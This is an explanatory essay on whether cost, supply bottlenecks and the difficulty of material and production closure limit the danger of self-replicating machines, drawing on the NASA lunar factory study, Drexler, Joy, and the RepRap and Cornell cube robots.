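# Whether the cost and difficulty of fabrication limit the danger from self-replicating machines

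## What is the argument that cost and difficulty keep self-replicating machines safe?

A self-replicating machine is one that can build a working copy of itself, given some environment and supplies. Taylor and Dorin (2020), in *Rise of the Self-Replicators*, a history of the idea, list several proposed uses, including mining asteroids, collecting solar energy and turning sea water into fresh water. The attraction is that an owner could pay for one machine and leave it to make the rest. After twenty rounds of doubling, there would be more than a million. This kind of growth has worried people since the 1860s, because a population that nobody can stop might use up the materials, energy and space that living things depend on. A common answer is that such machines are too expensive and too hard to build for this to happen, and that a machine made for a particular job is under little pressure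 to become one that spreads.

Amira Abdel-Rahman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) builds robots that look and move like large inchworms, each made of small pieces that join with magnets. A robot picks up pieces and attaches them either to the structure under construction or to a new robot. A computer program works out how many robots the job needs and whether each one should work on the structure, a copy of itself or a bigger robot, so no person has to direct the copying. But people have to make the pieces. The robots cannot build others from whatever they find, as Science News Explores' *How to prevent the robot replication apocalypse* explains, so their number stops growing when the pieces run out.

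### Kinds of replicator, kinds of cost

Definitions of self-replication differ on whether assembling a kit counts. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey of the field, Freitas and Merkle treat it as a question of degree. They call a machine self-replicating if it makes exact copies of itself, whether from blocks of pure elements, bars and wire, gears, or finished motors and computer chips. Taylor and Dorin are stricter in *Self-Reproducing Machines*, the opening chapter of their book, and require the machine to collect and process its own raw materials.

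Under the looser usage adopted here, the label "self-replicating" is a poor guide to how dangerous a machine is. Foresight Institute's *Self replicating machines and risk* shows why with two imagined machines. One makes tiny building blocks and assembles them into products, while the other only snaps together blocks that its owner has bought. The second has perhaps a tenth of the first one's functions, but it is much easier to make self-replicating because it has much less machinery to reproduce.

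The nanotechnology researchers Chris Phoenix and Eric Drexler use the term *autoproductive system* for a set of tools that people can use to make a duplicate set, but only with substantial outside help. The standard example is a blacksmith's tools. A blacksmith supplied with iron and fuel can use a hammer, tongs and anvil to make more hammers and tongs. Freitas and Merkle print a visitor's account of a larger example, a manufacturer of farm and food-processing equipment with its own foundry, woodworking shop, drafting office and toolroom. The visitor thought that the whole complex, except possibly the foundry, could duplicate itself if people helped.

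A *free-range replicator* is a machine that can copy itself in an unstructured environment, without prepared supplies or human help. Bacteria and dandelions do this. A machine that did it would have to make all its own components, which Taylor and Dorin call production closure, and find all its own raw materials, which they call material closure. In 2020 they called material closure a distant dream for any physical machine that manufactures.

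A *self-designing machine* produces the design of its successor, whether or not it also builds it. Taylor and Dorin, in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, trace the idea to two stories, S. Fowler Wright's *Automata* (1929) and John W. Campbell's *The Last Evolution* (1932), written long before researchers used a program to evolve the bodies of the GOLEM robots in 2000.

The cost of self-replicating machines also has two parts. The *first-copy cost*, *F*, is what it takes to design and build the first working replicator. The *marginal cost*, *m*, is what each further copy takes. A population of *N* machines therefore costs *F* + (*N* − 1)*m*. If *F* is enormous and *m* is tiny, almost nobody can build the first machine, but anyone who does can copy it cheaply. Freitas and Merkle quote a passage that contrasts chip factories with assemblers, hypothetical machines that build things molecule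 by molecule. A chip factory cannot make another chip factory, so the price of a production line has risen with every generation of chips. An assembler made of materials it can handle itself would cost about as little as its own products.

Taylor and Dorin classify self-replicating machines by their intended purpose. *Standard-replicators* only make faithful copies of themselves. *Evo-replicators* can also evolve, because their copies carry heritable variations on which natural selection acts. *Maker-replicators* are general-purpose manufacturing systems that produce other goods as well as copies of themselves. Most work on physical machines concerns maker-replicators, whose designers generally regard evolution as a hazard to prevent by design. Work on evo-replicators is mainly in software, where evolution is the goal. The categories can overlap, and the first serious theory of self-replicating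 machines described one that could both manufacture other goods and evolve.

### From Butler to Joy

In June 1863, less than four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the English writer Samuel Butler applied its theory to machinery in "Darwin Among the Machines", a letter to a Christchurch newspaper. Butler thought that people were creating their own successors. For the time being, machines would need humans to feed them, mend them and produce their offspring, and would treat humans kindly for that reason, but he could imagine machines one day having reproductive organs of their own. His novel *Erewhon* (1872) added an economic explanation. Hardly any machine, he pointed out, is made without other machines. Cost is no obstacle in his account, because people willingly spend "an incalculable amount of labour and time and thought" on making machines breed better,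 believing that it pays.

In the late 1940s, John von Neumann showed how a machine could copy itself, which had until then been an open question. There was a good reason to doubt that it could. Moshe Sipper and James Reggia illustrate the problem in Scientific American's *Go Forth and Replicate* with an architect who tries to draw a perfect blueprint of his own studio. The blueprint is in the studio, so the drawing must include a small blueprint, which must include a smaller one, and so on forever. Von Neumann's solution was for the machine to use its description twice. It first follows the description as instructions for building the new machine, then copies the description without reading it and puts the copy into the new machine. Similarly, the architect's blueprint need only include a plan for a photocopier. Once the crew has built the new studio and the photocopier, it ​copies the blueprint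 and leaves the copy there.

Von Neumann proved in detail that a machine could copy itself on a grid of squares, a world with no energy and no conservation of matter, where new parts appeared wherever the machine needed them. His proof answered the logical objection to self-replication but not the practical ones, which is why Taylor and Dorin can describe the remaining barriers to physical maker-replicators as "chiefly technical and economic rather than theoretical". The argument from cost concerns these remaining barriers.

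Freitas and Merkle found fears of runaway machines in every decade from the 1910s to the 2000s. Drexler's version shaped the later debate. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) proposed machines that would build things, including copies of themselves, molecule by molecule, and described how they might go wrong. In the passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than solar cells could crowd out real plants and fill the biosphere with inedible foliage. Artificial bacteria might displace natural bacteria even faster. People came to call this the grey goo problem.

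Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the danger of self-replicating machines to wide public attention in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy 2000), a *Wired* essay on robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Joy was not opposed to technology. He had enjoyed Drexler's book in the 1980s, then concluded from talks with physicists that nanotechnology might not work, or not soon. In 1999 a physicist friend told him that electronics built from single molecules had become practical, and he went back to the book and found warnings he had forgotten. Joy wrote that these three technologies differ from earlier dangerous ones because their products can copy themselves. A bomb goes off once, he wrote, "but one bot can become many".

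Much of Joy's essay is about what it takes to build dangerous technologies. Building a nuclear weapon took rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes tended to need large-scale activities. Those requirements kept the weapons mostly in the hands of states. Joy expected the new technologies to need only knowledge, with no large plant or rare materials, so a small group or one person could cause a catastrophe by accident or on purpose. He also thought the breakthrough to uncontrolled replication might come suddenly, and did not assume that the last step would be large and hard. He proposed relinquishment, in which people would agree not to develop the most dangerous of these technologies and would give up pursuing some kinds of knowledge. He thought the key advance towards assemblers was quite likely to come within twenty years. Twenty years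 later, Taylor and Dorin described work on physical maker-replicators as mostly still at the stage of concepts and prototypes.

### The premises

Someone who finds Joy's fears overblown, at least where physical machines are concerned, can set out the case like this.

1. Large-scale danger needs sustained multiplication outside human control. A dozen misbehaving robots are an industrial accident. The special danger of replicators appears only if copies go on making copies and nobody can stop them.
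2. Each copy needs costly parts, plant and skill. Motors, bearings and chips come out of specialised factories, and those factories depend on others, and on the people who run them.
3. So multiplication has to pass through bottlenecks that are few and visible. Somebody must supply the chips, the purified feedstock and the power, and can notice unusual demand or cut it off.
4. People copy a machine made for a task because it does the task well. What decides whether a design has descendants is its usefulness to its owners, and a talent for spreading contributes nothing to that.
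5. So machines of this kind are hard to make dangerous, and unlikely to become dangerous unaided.

An invented example shows how the second and third premises work together. Suppose that each copy needs $100 worth of components that the machines cannot make. Going from one machine to 1,048,576 takes twenty doublings and about $105 million worth of components, half of it for the last doubling. The exponential growth that makes replicators alarming also makes spending on components grow exponentially, and somebody has to pay for those components and a supplier has to provide them. This constraint on growth comes from the marginal cost of each copy. A high first-copy cost delays the first machine and limits who can build it, but does not affect how fast the population grows afterwards.

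The fourth premise concerns what the machines would become rather than the resources they would have. It rests on the notion of *selection pressure*, the degree to which some variants leave more copies than others because of how they differ. Farmers have bred dairy cows for milk over many generations without getting a cow that overruns the countryside, because the farmer decides which animals breed. According to this argument, people would likewise decide which useful machines get copied.

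### Who has held it

Writers on the subject have tended to hold only parts of this argument, and Drexler comes closest to making all of it. In 2004 he and Phoenix published *Safe exponential manufacturing*, a paper meant to correct the picture that his own book had spread. They had come to think small self-copying robots would be a needlessly complicated and inefficient way to manufacture anything, and that the sensible design was a desktop factory full of fixed machinery. According to the press release, Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), a machine taken out of such a factory would be "as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket". A companion release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), added that the factory itself would be about as mobile as a desktop printer and would need purified raw materials. The paper's abstract grants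 that somebody could use advanced nanotechnology to build a dangerous replicator, but only "with great difficulty and little incentive". Phoenix and Drexler still wanted a ban on building one, and they thought ordinary weapons made with the same technology were the bigger problem.

Hod Lipson, a roboticist at Columbia University, told Science News Explores that runaway replication would not be an issue with the MIT inchworms because the robots need humans to build their parts. He added that future robots might overcome this limit by making parts from materials that other robots had gathered, which would raise many questions to address. Ryan Jenkins, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, told the same magazine that a takeover by self-replicating robots was probably not coming soon and "doesn't keep me up at night". *Self-replicating Machines*, an overview from the engineers'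 professional body IEEE, similarly describes existing partial replicators as dependent on special feedstock, outside energy, or a person to complete each cycle of copying.

*It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, an enthusiast's post on the forum LessWrong, makes a much stronger version of the same claim. It holds that the smallest technological system able to reproduce itself is the entire economy, and then proposes a machine that relies on parts bought from that economy. A commenter on the post gave an example of how hard it is to remove the people. The commenter's former employer had tried for more than a decade to automate its production fully, and its robotic machining cells commonly ran unattended for six hours or more, but the company still needed staff on hand.

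*Machine Self-awareness*, a June 2010 Scientific American article by Larry Greenemeier, supports the premise about tasks. It says that intelligent machines at the time were mostly designed to perform specific tasks under known conditions. The article does not discuss cost. Lipson, whom Greenemeier interviewed, expected the situation to change because people will have more need of machines that look after themselves as tasks become more complex. The article's reassurance comes from the logician Selmer Bringsjord, who held that a properly programmed machine simply follows its program. Will Wright, the designer of the Sims games, was more frightened. He foresaw machines that understand their own construction, improve it and replicate, with generations only hours long.

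Taylor and Dorin give the most careful version of this argument, and they apply it only to large physical evo-replicators, roughly human-sized or bigger, which are the machines that Butler and his successors feared. In *The Next Evolution*, the closing chapter of their book, they do not expect these machines to be a danger in the near term because of the complexity of the design, the likely costs relative to short-term benefits, and the risks of operating them. Those risks give builders a reason not to make a machine that might escape their control. Taylor and Dorin call the hurdles immense but apparently not insurmountable, and they think these machines are the least likely of all the replicators in their survey to arrive soon. They do not offer the same reassurance about molecular machines, for which energy and raw materials are less of an obstacle, or about software, which they regard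 as the most pressing near-term risk.

### Three routes to harm

A machine population could get out of control in more than one way, and the premises have to close each of them.

The first is an accident, in which someone builds a replicator for a legitimate purpose and it keeps copying itself when it should stop, or escapes from where it belongs. Joy thought that grey goo could begin with a simple laboratory accident. The counterargument is that a machine outside its factory would have no chips, purified feedstock or power socket, so it could not keep copying itself.

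Evolution is slower and does not require a single dramatic failure. Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, described it in a talk at Cambridge in about 1867. He imagined a machine that makes others like itself, with slight accidental differences. Those best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and run the longest, and natural selection would be "in full operation", as quoted by Taylor and Dorin. Here the argument depends on its claim about task-specific machines, which is that either the copies do not vary in ways they can pass on, or people keep deciding which of them to copy. If neither condition holds, Taylor and Dorin expect trouble early, because even very simple evo-replicators with almost no intelligence might deprive the existing ecosystem of matter, energy and space. They also describe self-design as a kind of supercharged evolution, in which a parent designs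 improved offspring instead of waiting for a beneficial mutation.

The remaining route is deliberate construction by a state, a terrorist group or a lone enthusiast who wants a machine that spreads. Such a builder picks the design for its ability to spread, so the premise about task-specific machines gives no protection. The argument then depends entirely on cost, the visibility of the bottlenecks, and the lack of incentive that Phoenix and Drexler mention. But Taylor and Dorin think the financial returns from building the first maker-replicator are large enough that some company or research group will eventually succeed. Anyone who then wanted a free-range replicator could start from a working machine.

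## Why is it hard for a machine to make all of its own parts?

A machine that copies itself from raw materials must also make the tools it uses to make its parts, because the copy will need them too. In the summer of 1980, a NASA study team designed a factory for the Moon that was supposed to do this. The study's proceedings, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), give a simple test, which is to imagine the factory taken apart into its smallest components. If the factory could not have made every one of them, it cannot copy itself without help.

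A factory that passes the test has production closure, but it also needs material closure. The NASA team added energy closure, meaning the factory can generate enough energy, in the right form, to build its copy, and information closure, meaning it can direct the work without outside control. The factory also has to make enough of each part, and make them quickly enough to finish the copy on time.

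### Down the parts list

Suppose a robot has an aluminium frame, electric motors in its joints, bearings that let its shafts turn, and a chip that controls it. It has to build another robot from rock and sunlight.

Even the frame, which looks easy to make, requires a lot of other equipment. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the NASA team's report, describes the team's plan to cast aluminium parts in plaster moulds (LMF stands for Lunar Manufacturing Facility). The robot needs a furnace to melt the aluminium, and the furnace needs a lining that can withstand the heat. The team proposed linings of alumina, an oxide of aluminium. To make one, the robot needs a mill that grinds the oxide to powder with steel balls, a magnet to remove specks of steel from the powder, a mould to shape the lining, and a kiln, which also needs a lining. All of this equipment must be added to the parts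 list, as must the equipment for making the steel balls.

Peter Marinko, a metallurgist who spent his career in industrial process engineering, thinks people who write about replicators overlook this kind of problem. His post *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026), on the interstellar exploration site Centauri Dreams, discusses space probes that would fly to another star, mine an asteroid there and build more probes. He wrote that he knew of no study that had worked out, process by process, how to get from raw rock to a first furnace lining.

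The motor contains coils of wire, which need insulation so that current cannot jump from one turn to the next. On Earth nearly all insulation is plastic, which comes from the petrochemical industry. The NASA team planned to do without plastic. Its factory would deposit aluminium vapour on a plate to form a thin sheet, slice the sheet into wire with a laser, and wrap the wire in thread spun from molten basalt. That removes the need for an oil refinery, but the factory would also have to make a vapour chamber, a laser and a spinning machine. One of Marinko's commenters saw no need to avoid plastics, because carbon and water from asteroids can be turned into methane and the rest is "just regular chemistry". That may be right, but the robot would then have to build a chemical plant.

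Bearings need very clean steel and a very accurate shape. In *What the Comments Taught Me*, Marinko (2026) wrote that one speck of oxide a thousandth of a millimetre across can start a crack in a bearing under constant load, and that bearings must be accurate to around a thousandth of a millimetre. The laser that the NASA team chose for finishing its parts could cut to about a hundredth of a millimetre per centimetre, roughly ten times too coarse, so the robot would need another machine for grinding bearings and some way of measuring them.

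Chips are the hardest parts to make. Marinko calls a modern chip factory "arguably the most complex artifact humanity has built" and says it needs tens of thousands of specialised inputs. The NASA appendix allows seven tonnes and about 20 kilowatts for a plant to make the lunar factory's chips, citing a personal communication. Chips were much simpler in 1980, and a replicator might manage with simple ones. But one commenter on Marinko's posts, who writes as someone from the industry and was the most optimistic about furnace linings, agreed with him that chips were by far the biggest hurdle.

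The robot must also make the parts for its power supply. The NASA factory would run on sunlight, so it would have to make about 10,000 square metres of solar cells for each copy.

### Does the list ever end?

Each time the designers fill a gap by adding a machine, that machine may have parts that none of the existing machines can make. The NASA report gives a condition for this process to stop. Suppose the design starts with *P* parts, and making each part requires, on average, *r* new parts. The first round adds *rP* parts, the next adds *r*²*P*, and so on. The parts list grows forever if *r* is 1 or more, and otherwise ends up with *P*/(1 − *r*) parts. A design that starts with 1,000 parts would finish with 2,000 if *r* is 0.5, 10,000 if *r* is 0.9, and 100,000 if *r* is 0.99. The number of parts in the finished design therefore depends heavily on how many the new machines share with the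 old ones. A mill built from the same beams, bolts and motors as the robot adds very few new parts.

Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro, who produced one of the two designs in the NASA report, argued that the list must be finite. If you took apart every machine in existence, you would have a finite number of kinds of part. Making them takes a finite number of operations, and because one machine can do several operations, it takes even fewer machines. This seems right, but it only shows that the list is no longer than an inventory of world industry, which does reproduce itself with people's help. The report says that nobody knows the minimum size of a self-sufficient "machine economy". The LessWrong post claims that nothing smaller than the entire economy will do, which is one possible answer.

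Von Neumann argued that a machine with enough parts can build others at least as complex as itself. Below that minimum, it can only build simpler machines, so each generation is simpler than the last until the line dies out. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* turns this into a theorem. It gives every machine a number, its generation rank, and proves that in most cases the rank falls from parent to offspring. The fall is avoidable if and only if the parent's rank meets a threshold. The paper also derives the minimum information needed to specify a machine whose descendants do not degenerate.

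Some simple things can copy themselves. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, von Neumann told an audience in 1949 that self-replication was trivial, since even crystals can do it, and that he was looking for the minimum complexity needed for evolution by natural selection. A crystal can copy itself because the solution around it contains exactly the material it needs, already in the right form.

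Taylor and Dorin explain in *The Next Evolution* that a self-replicating machine can be simpler if it leaves more of the work to its surroundings, but can reproduce in a wider range of places if it does more of the work itself. The NASA team considered an extreme case, a robot that "reproduces" by putting a fuse into another robot that is complete except for the fuse. In von Neumann's informal model, a machine in a sea of spare parts picks up one part after another and throws back those it does not need. How complex a machine must be to reproduce itself therefore depends on what its surroundings supply.

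The NASA team planned to develop its factory in steps, starting with finished parts and ending with raw materials. At first a robot arm would build a copy of itself from finished parts, and the copy would have to build another to prove that it could also replicate. The robot would then make other products from finished parts. Next it would receive only metal bars, sheets and ingots, and would have to make the parts and all the machines for making parts. In the last phase, which the team expected to be the hardest, it would receive only soil and ore.

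The Moon and the asteroids are very poor surroundings for a replicator. Many of the problems Marinko describes come from having no water, no air and hardly any gravity. On Earth, all three help to separate metals from rock, and a replicator would also find scrap steel, copper wire and discarded motors. The evidence from space therefore makes closure look harder than it would be for the machines that people such as Joy worried about. It does not exaggerate the difficulty of making chips, which depends much less on where the factory is.

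### The lunar factory

The NASA team assumed that a 100-tonne "seed" would land on the Moon and spend a year unpacking itself into a disc 120 metres across. Robots would dig up soil, a chemical plant would extract the elements from it, and other machines would make parts and assemble them under a canopy of solar cells. The factory would then make 100 tonnes of its own components every year, so its replication time would be one year.

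These numbers were starting assumptions. The team chose 100 tonnes partly because four Apollo missions could have landed roughly that much, and partly because some of the equipment would not work if it were much smaller. It chose one year for similar reasons. The team's estimates for the separate subsystems added up to between 63 and 146 tonnes, which it took as tentative evidence that the factory was feasible. But the lower total includes only 137 kilograms for all the machines that make parts, so it must leave out the seven-tonne chip plant.

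According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a later book by Freitas and Merkle, the lunar team aimed for 100% closure of materials, parts and energy, including a chip plant on site, though people on Earth might still supply some of the information. Marinko wrote that the study assumed 90–96% closure, but the report gives that range for earlier studies of space factories that did not replicate.

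For materials, the team could calculate how close it came. Suppose an element makes up a fraction *O* of the finished machine and a fraction *I* of lunar soil, and the factory extracts a fraction *E* of the element from the soil it processes. The factory then has to process *R* = *O*/(*E* × *I*) kilograms of soil to get enough of that element for one kilogram of machine. The team set *E* at 0.93. Aluminium makes up 6.8% of the soil in the report's table, so a machine that is half aluminium needs about 8 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million, so a machine that is 1% copper needs about 750 kilograms.

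The factory can extract all the elements from the same soil, so the element that is scarcest relative to need determines how much it has to dig. A machine with the same mixture of 84 elements as American industry would need 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine. The team reduced this to 45 kilograms by designing a factory that uses only 18 elements, which allowed them to claim full material closure on paper.

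The team could not prove that the system could make all of its own parts (production closure). That would have required a complete parts list, and the appendix estimates that this kind of analysis would take tens of thousands of working hours for even the simplest system. The team instead assumed that an average part weighs 100 grams, which gives about a million parts of perhaps a thousand kinds. It then argued that four processes (casting, vapour deposition, extrusion and laser machining) could make the kinds of part found in most machines, such as bolts, shafts, springs and pipes. A single casting robot would have to prepare a mould every 30 seconds, all year. The appendix calls the team's reasoning a plausibility argument and says that a rigorous demonstration was beyond the scope of the study.

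The report also suggests that full closure may not be worthwhile. All the designs it compares could get more than 90% of their materials from 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine, but getting the rest took ten to a thousand times as much soil. According to the report, it might be cheaper to stop at 90–95% and send the remainder from Earth as *vitamin parts*, components that the factory cannot make and must be given for each copy. Its examples are microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light and hard to make.

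### How fast a population grows

If each factory builds one copy a year, the NASA report's growth table shows 512 factories after ten working years and 524,288 after twenty. The table leaves out wear, so it treats every factory ever built as still working.

Let *T* be the replication time and *L* the average working life. Each machine completes 1/*T* copies a year on average, and a fraction 1/*L* of the machines fail each year. A population of *N* machines therefore changes at the rate

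d*N*/d*t* = (1/*T* − 1/*L*) *N*.

A population of self-replicating machines grows only if *L*, a machine's average working life, is greater than *T*, the time it takes to copy itself. The ratio *L*/*T* is the reproduction number, the average number of working copies that a machine completes before it fails. A factory that takes a year to copy itself and breaks down after nine months never finishes a copy, even if it can make all of its own parts.

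A growing population doubles every 0.693/(1/*T* − 1/*L*) years, where *T* is the time a machine takes to copy itself and *L* is how long it lasts, both in years. If machines last five years and take two years to copy themselves, the population grows at 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 per year and doubles in about 2.3 years. If the replication time falls to six months, the rate rises to 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 per year and the population doubles in about 4.6 months.

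This equation treats copies as appearing at a steady average rate. Growth is slower if every copy takes exactly *T* to build and is lost if its parent breaks down before finishing it. The two doubling times in the example then become about 4.7 years and about 7 months, and *L* has to be at least 1.44 times *T* for the population to grow.

Fragile machines are safer, but extra durability hardly matters once a machine lasts many times longer than it takes to copy itself. With a replication time of six months, doubling the working life from five years to ten raises the growth rate from 1.8 to 1.9 per year. Halving the replication time instead raises it to 3.8.

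### When the vitamin parts run out

The growth equation assumes that nothing runs out. If each copy needs a set of vitamin parts and there are only 1,000 sets, the machines can make only 1,000 copies. Starting from one machine, that is just under ten doublings, since ten would take 1,023 copies. With a doubling time of 4.6 months, the stock would be gone in less than four years.

Marinko made this argument in reply to a reader, Alex Tolley, who had suggested a way around the closure problem. A factory ship could travel from star to star, building probes that cannot replicate, until it ran out of "vitamin" parts, the components it could not make. Marinko thought this was a good idea, and also that Tolley was conceding his point. Dividing the ship's stock of vitamin parts by the amount each copy needs gives the number of copies that can be made. Marinko mistakenly calls this the number of generations.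 If the machines double in number each generation, enough parts for 1,000 copies would last only about ten generations.

Randy Chung, another reader, had suggested that a factory growing by 1% a day would double in 70 days. Marinko replied that a factory that can make 99% of itself and has to import the rest stops doubling when the imports run out.

A steady supply of vitamin parts does not restore exponential growth. If *s* sets arrive each year, the machines can complete at most *s* copies a year. If there are *N* machines with a working life of *L* years, *N*/*L* of them fail each year. The population levels off when failures equal new copies, at *N* = *sL*. With 1,000 sets a year and a working life of five years, there will never be more than about 5,000 machines, no matter how quickly they build. If they could salvage the vitamin parts from broken machines, the population could pass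 5,000, but it would grow by at most 1,000 a year.

How much these limits matter depends on what the missing parts are. If each copy needs 4 kilograms of them, a million copies need 4,000 tonnes, which would be hard to buy without anyone noticing. At 95% closure, each copy of the NASA factory would need 5 tonnes from Earth. The 511 copies made in the first ten years would need about 2,555 tonnes, or around a hundred Apollo missions by the NASA report's estimate of what one mission could carry.

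If the only part a machine can't make is a chip that weighs 4 grams, a million copies need 4 tonnes of chips, which one lorry could deliver. The percentage of its own mass that a machine can make is therefore a poor guide to whether the missing parts form the visible bottleneck that the argument from cost relies on.

### Building up to closure, and the objection from life

Chung mainly suggested that a probe need not carry a complete factory. It could make a few crude tools, use those to make better ones, and continue in this way, as people did in moving from stone tools to steel. Marinko said that this was essentially the case made by Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada. Ellery is far less doubtful than Marinko in *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022). Metzger and colleagues propose something similar for the Moon in *Bootstrapping Space Industry*. People would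 operate the equipment remotely, and it would start out unable to replicate fully but approach full closure in stages. Their simple modelling suggested that landing 12 tonnes over about 20 years could be enough.

Marinko accepts that simple tools can make more advanced ones, step by step. But he objects that nobody has counted the steps or worked out how much energy, time and imported material each one requires, and that people had a whole planet's ores, water and air to draw on. He has started a study, Project Hephaistos, that will list every component a probe cannot make for itself, with its mass. Until such a list exists, estimates of how long closure will take are mostly guesses. However long it takes, a population that reaches closure would no longer need vitamin parts, so the limits on its growth would be temporary.

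Another reader, Henry Cordova, raised what Marinko called the deepest challenge. Living things replicate themselves and cover the Earth, and nobody designed them. If undirected chemistry could achieve closure, it can hardly be impossible for engineers.

Marinko answered that life avoids most of the hard items on the parts list. A cell does not need pure silicon, a vacuum or bearings accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre. Life also has plenty of time and can tolerate errors, since most offspring die and selection keeps what works. He argued that self-replication is far harder for a probe, which has to build a particular object to specified tolerances within decades.

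This is a good answer for someone planning a space mission, but it is less reassuring to someone worried about runaway machines. A machine can be dangerous without meeting a specification, as long as it keeps making copies that work well enough to make more. Marinko himself says that engineers who relaxed their requirements far enough for the biological strategy to work would have "seeded a biosphere" and could no longer say what it would become.

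He also treats slowness as one of the disadvantages that come with replication in living things, but most of the delay came before modern cells existed. Evolution took a very long time to produce a cell that makes all its own parts. Cells alive today do not have to repeat that process, and many of them divide within hours. Likewise, the difficulty of design could delay the first fully closed replicator by decades without making its millionth copy any harder to build than its second. But a machine that still needed a chip from a factory would need another chip for every copy.

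## How close have built machines come to copying themselves?

The machines people have built need far more from outside than a chip. *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes self-manufacturing, in which a machine makes its own parts from raw materials, from self-assembly, in which it puts parts together into a copy of itself. A complete replicator would do both. Jones, Haufe and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet made an artificial machine that could copy itself from raw materials without help.

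Most of the early machines could only assemble parts supplied to them. In the 1950s Lionel and Roger Penrose made wooden blocks with interlocking edges, which hooked together into copies of an arrangement when someone shook the surface they lay on. In 2002 Moses, a master's student in New Mexico, built a machine from 16 types of snap-together part. It could build a copy of itself if someone supplied enough parts, but its structure was not stiff enough and it needed help to finish. A year later, a robot built by Suthakorn, Cushing and Chirikjian assembled a replica of itself from ready-made subsystems in 135 seconds.

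### A stack of cubes

In 2005 Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and two colleagues, then at Cornell University, built a robot that was a stack of four plastic cubes, each about 10 centimetres across. Their short paper in *Nature*, *Self-Reproducing Machines*, has the same title as Taylor and Dorin's chapter. Each cube has two halves that swivel against each other, so a stack of them can bend and twist like an arm. Each cube contains a motor, electromagnets for gripping other cubes, and a microprocessor.

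Cornell's announcement, *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005), describes how a robot made of four stacked cubes uses four new cubes to copy itself. The stack bends over and sets its top cube on the table. The remaining three cubes then pick up new cubes from feeding stations and add them to it. A robot cannot reach over another robot of its own height, so the unfinished copy has to help by standing itself up.

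The robot took two and a half minutes to copy itself, according to Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves*. People refilled the two feeding points but did not otherwise intervene, according to the *Nature* caption reproduced in the blog post *Robotics* (2005). The robot drew electricity through contacts in the table. *Evolved and Designed Self-Reproducing Modular Robotics* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and colleagues, 2007) reported two physical versions, each of which achieved two generations.

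Each cube weighed 625 grams, according to *Simplicity may be key to robotic self-reproduction* (2007), so a four-cube copy weighed 2.5 kilograms. The robot only arranged the cubes, which were supplied ready-made. Each cube even came with the complete replication program installed, whereas von Neumann's machine had to copy its own description and put it into its offspring.

Gregory Chirikjian, one of the builders of the 2003 robot, made a similar complaint in an interview with Peter Weiss for Science News. He said the Cornell team had assembled complex starting materials in a trivial way, and that he would be more impressed by a robot that turned simpler parts into something more complex. His own group's robot had also started from ready-made subsystems.

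Like Freitas and Merkle, Lipson saw self-replication as a matter of degree. Rabbits, for example, replicate well in a forest, poorly in a desert and even worse in deep space. He and his colleagues proposed a measure that scores a machine lower if it is very simple, makes imperfect copies or needs a lot of help from its surroundings. The cube robot would score low on two of those three counts. It also did nothing useful, and Lipson told Live Science that making robots with more cubes posed practical difficulties.

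### A printer that prints some of a printer

Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at Bath University, set out to build a machine that would make parts for copies of itself, which people would then assemble. His RepRap project, which started in 2004, produced a 3D printer that melts plastic filament and lays it down in layers. Jones and colleagues, who include Bowyer, chose this method partly because it would be easy to reproduce. They rejected milling because cutting metal takes large forces, so a milling machine needs a massive cast base. They also rejected printing processes that use lasers or inkjet heads, because a printer was unlikely to be able to make either.

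The first production RepRap, built in 2007, got its plastic parts from a commercial machine. It then printed the plastic parts for a second RepRap, apart from one belt tensioner, which the second printer made for itself on 29 May 2008. The second printer worked as well as the first.

RepRap made 48% of its own parts by number, or 13% if nuts, bolts and washers count as parts. The RepRap project's website gave 70%. These figures are a poor guide to how hard the missing parts are to make. In his doctoral thesis, *Towards a self-manufacturing rapid prototyping machine* (2009), Edward Sells, who worked on the project, did not expect the printer to make its own motors, conductive cable, heating element or some of its electronics until the far future. Motors and electronics are also among the hardest items to make on the lunar factory's parts list.

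The second version of the printer, Mendel, still made 48% of its parts. Some users raised this to 57% by replacing its rolling bearings with plain ones. Mendel was about half a metre wide but could print nothing wider than 20 centimetres, and its frame was made of metal rods cut to length.

RepRap came closer to self-sufficiency in its raw material. One of the plastics it uses, polylactic acid, can be made from starch, and Jones and colleagues thought that someone with a small starch crop could make it at home. The printer does none of this chemistry. The awkward step is drying the lactic acid until it contains less than one part of water in ten million, which they did by heating it and passing dry nitrogen over it for half an hour.

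A Mendel contains 1,110 millilitres of printed plastic and prints about 19 millilitres an hour, so it takes about 58 hours to print a set of parts for another Mendel. Mendels typically ran for several hundred hours without a fault. In 300 hours a Mendel could print five sets, so wear would not have kept its reproduction number below one.

People had to buy the other parts, assemble the printer and adjust it until it was as accurate as its parent. The adjustment stops errors from building up over generations, but it requires measuring instruments that the printer cannot make. The materials for a Mendel cost €350 at retail prices, or about €350 million for a million printers, not counting labor.

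Bowyer meant the RepRap printer to depend on people. He took the idea from partnerships in nature that benefit both species, such as the one between flowers and the insects that pollinate them. People would assemble new printers, and in return the printers would make them useful goods.

There were four RepRaps at the start of 2008, and Jones and colleagues estimated that there were about 4,500 RepRaps and related machines two and a half years later. That is about ten doublings, or one every three months. But they could not tell how many of these machines had come from other RepRaps. Some were RepStraps, which can make parts for a RepRap but not a significant share of their own.

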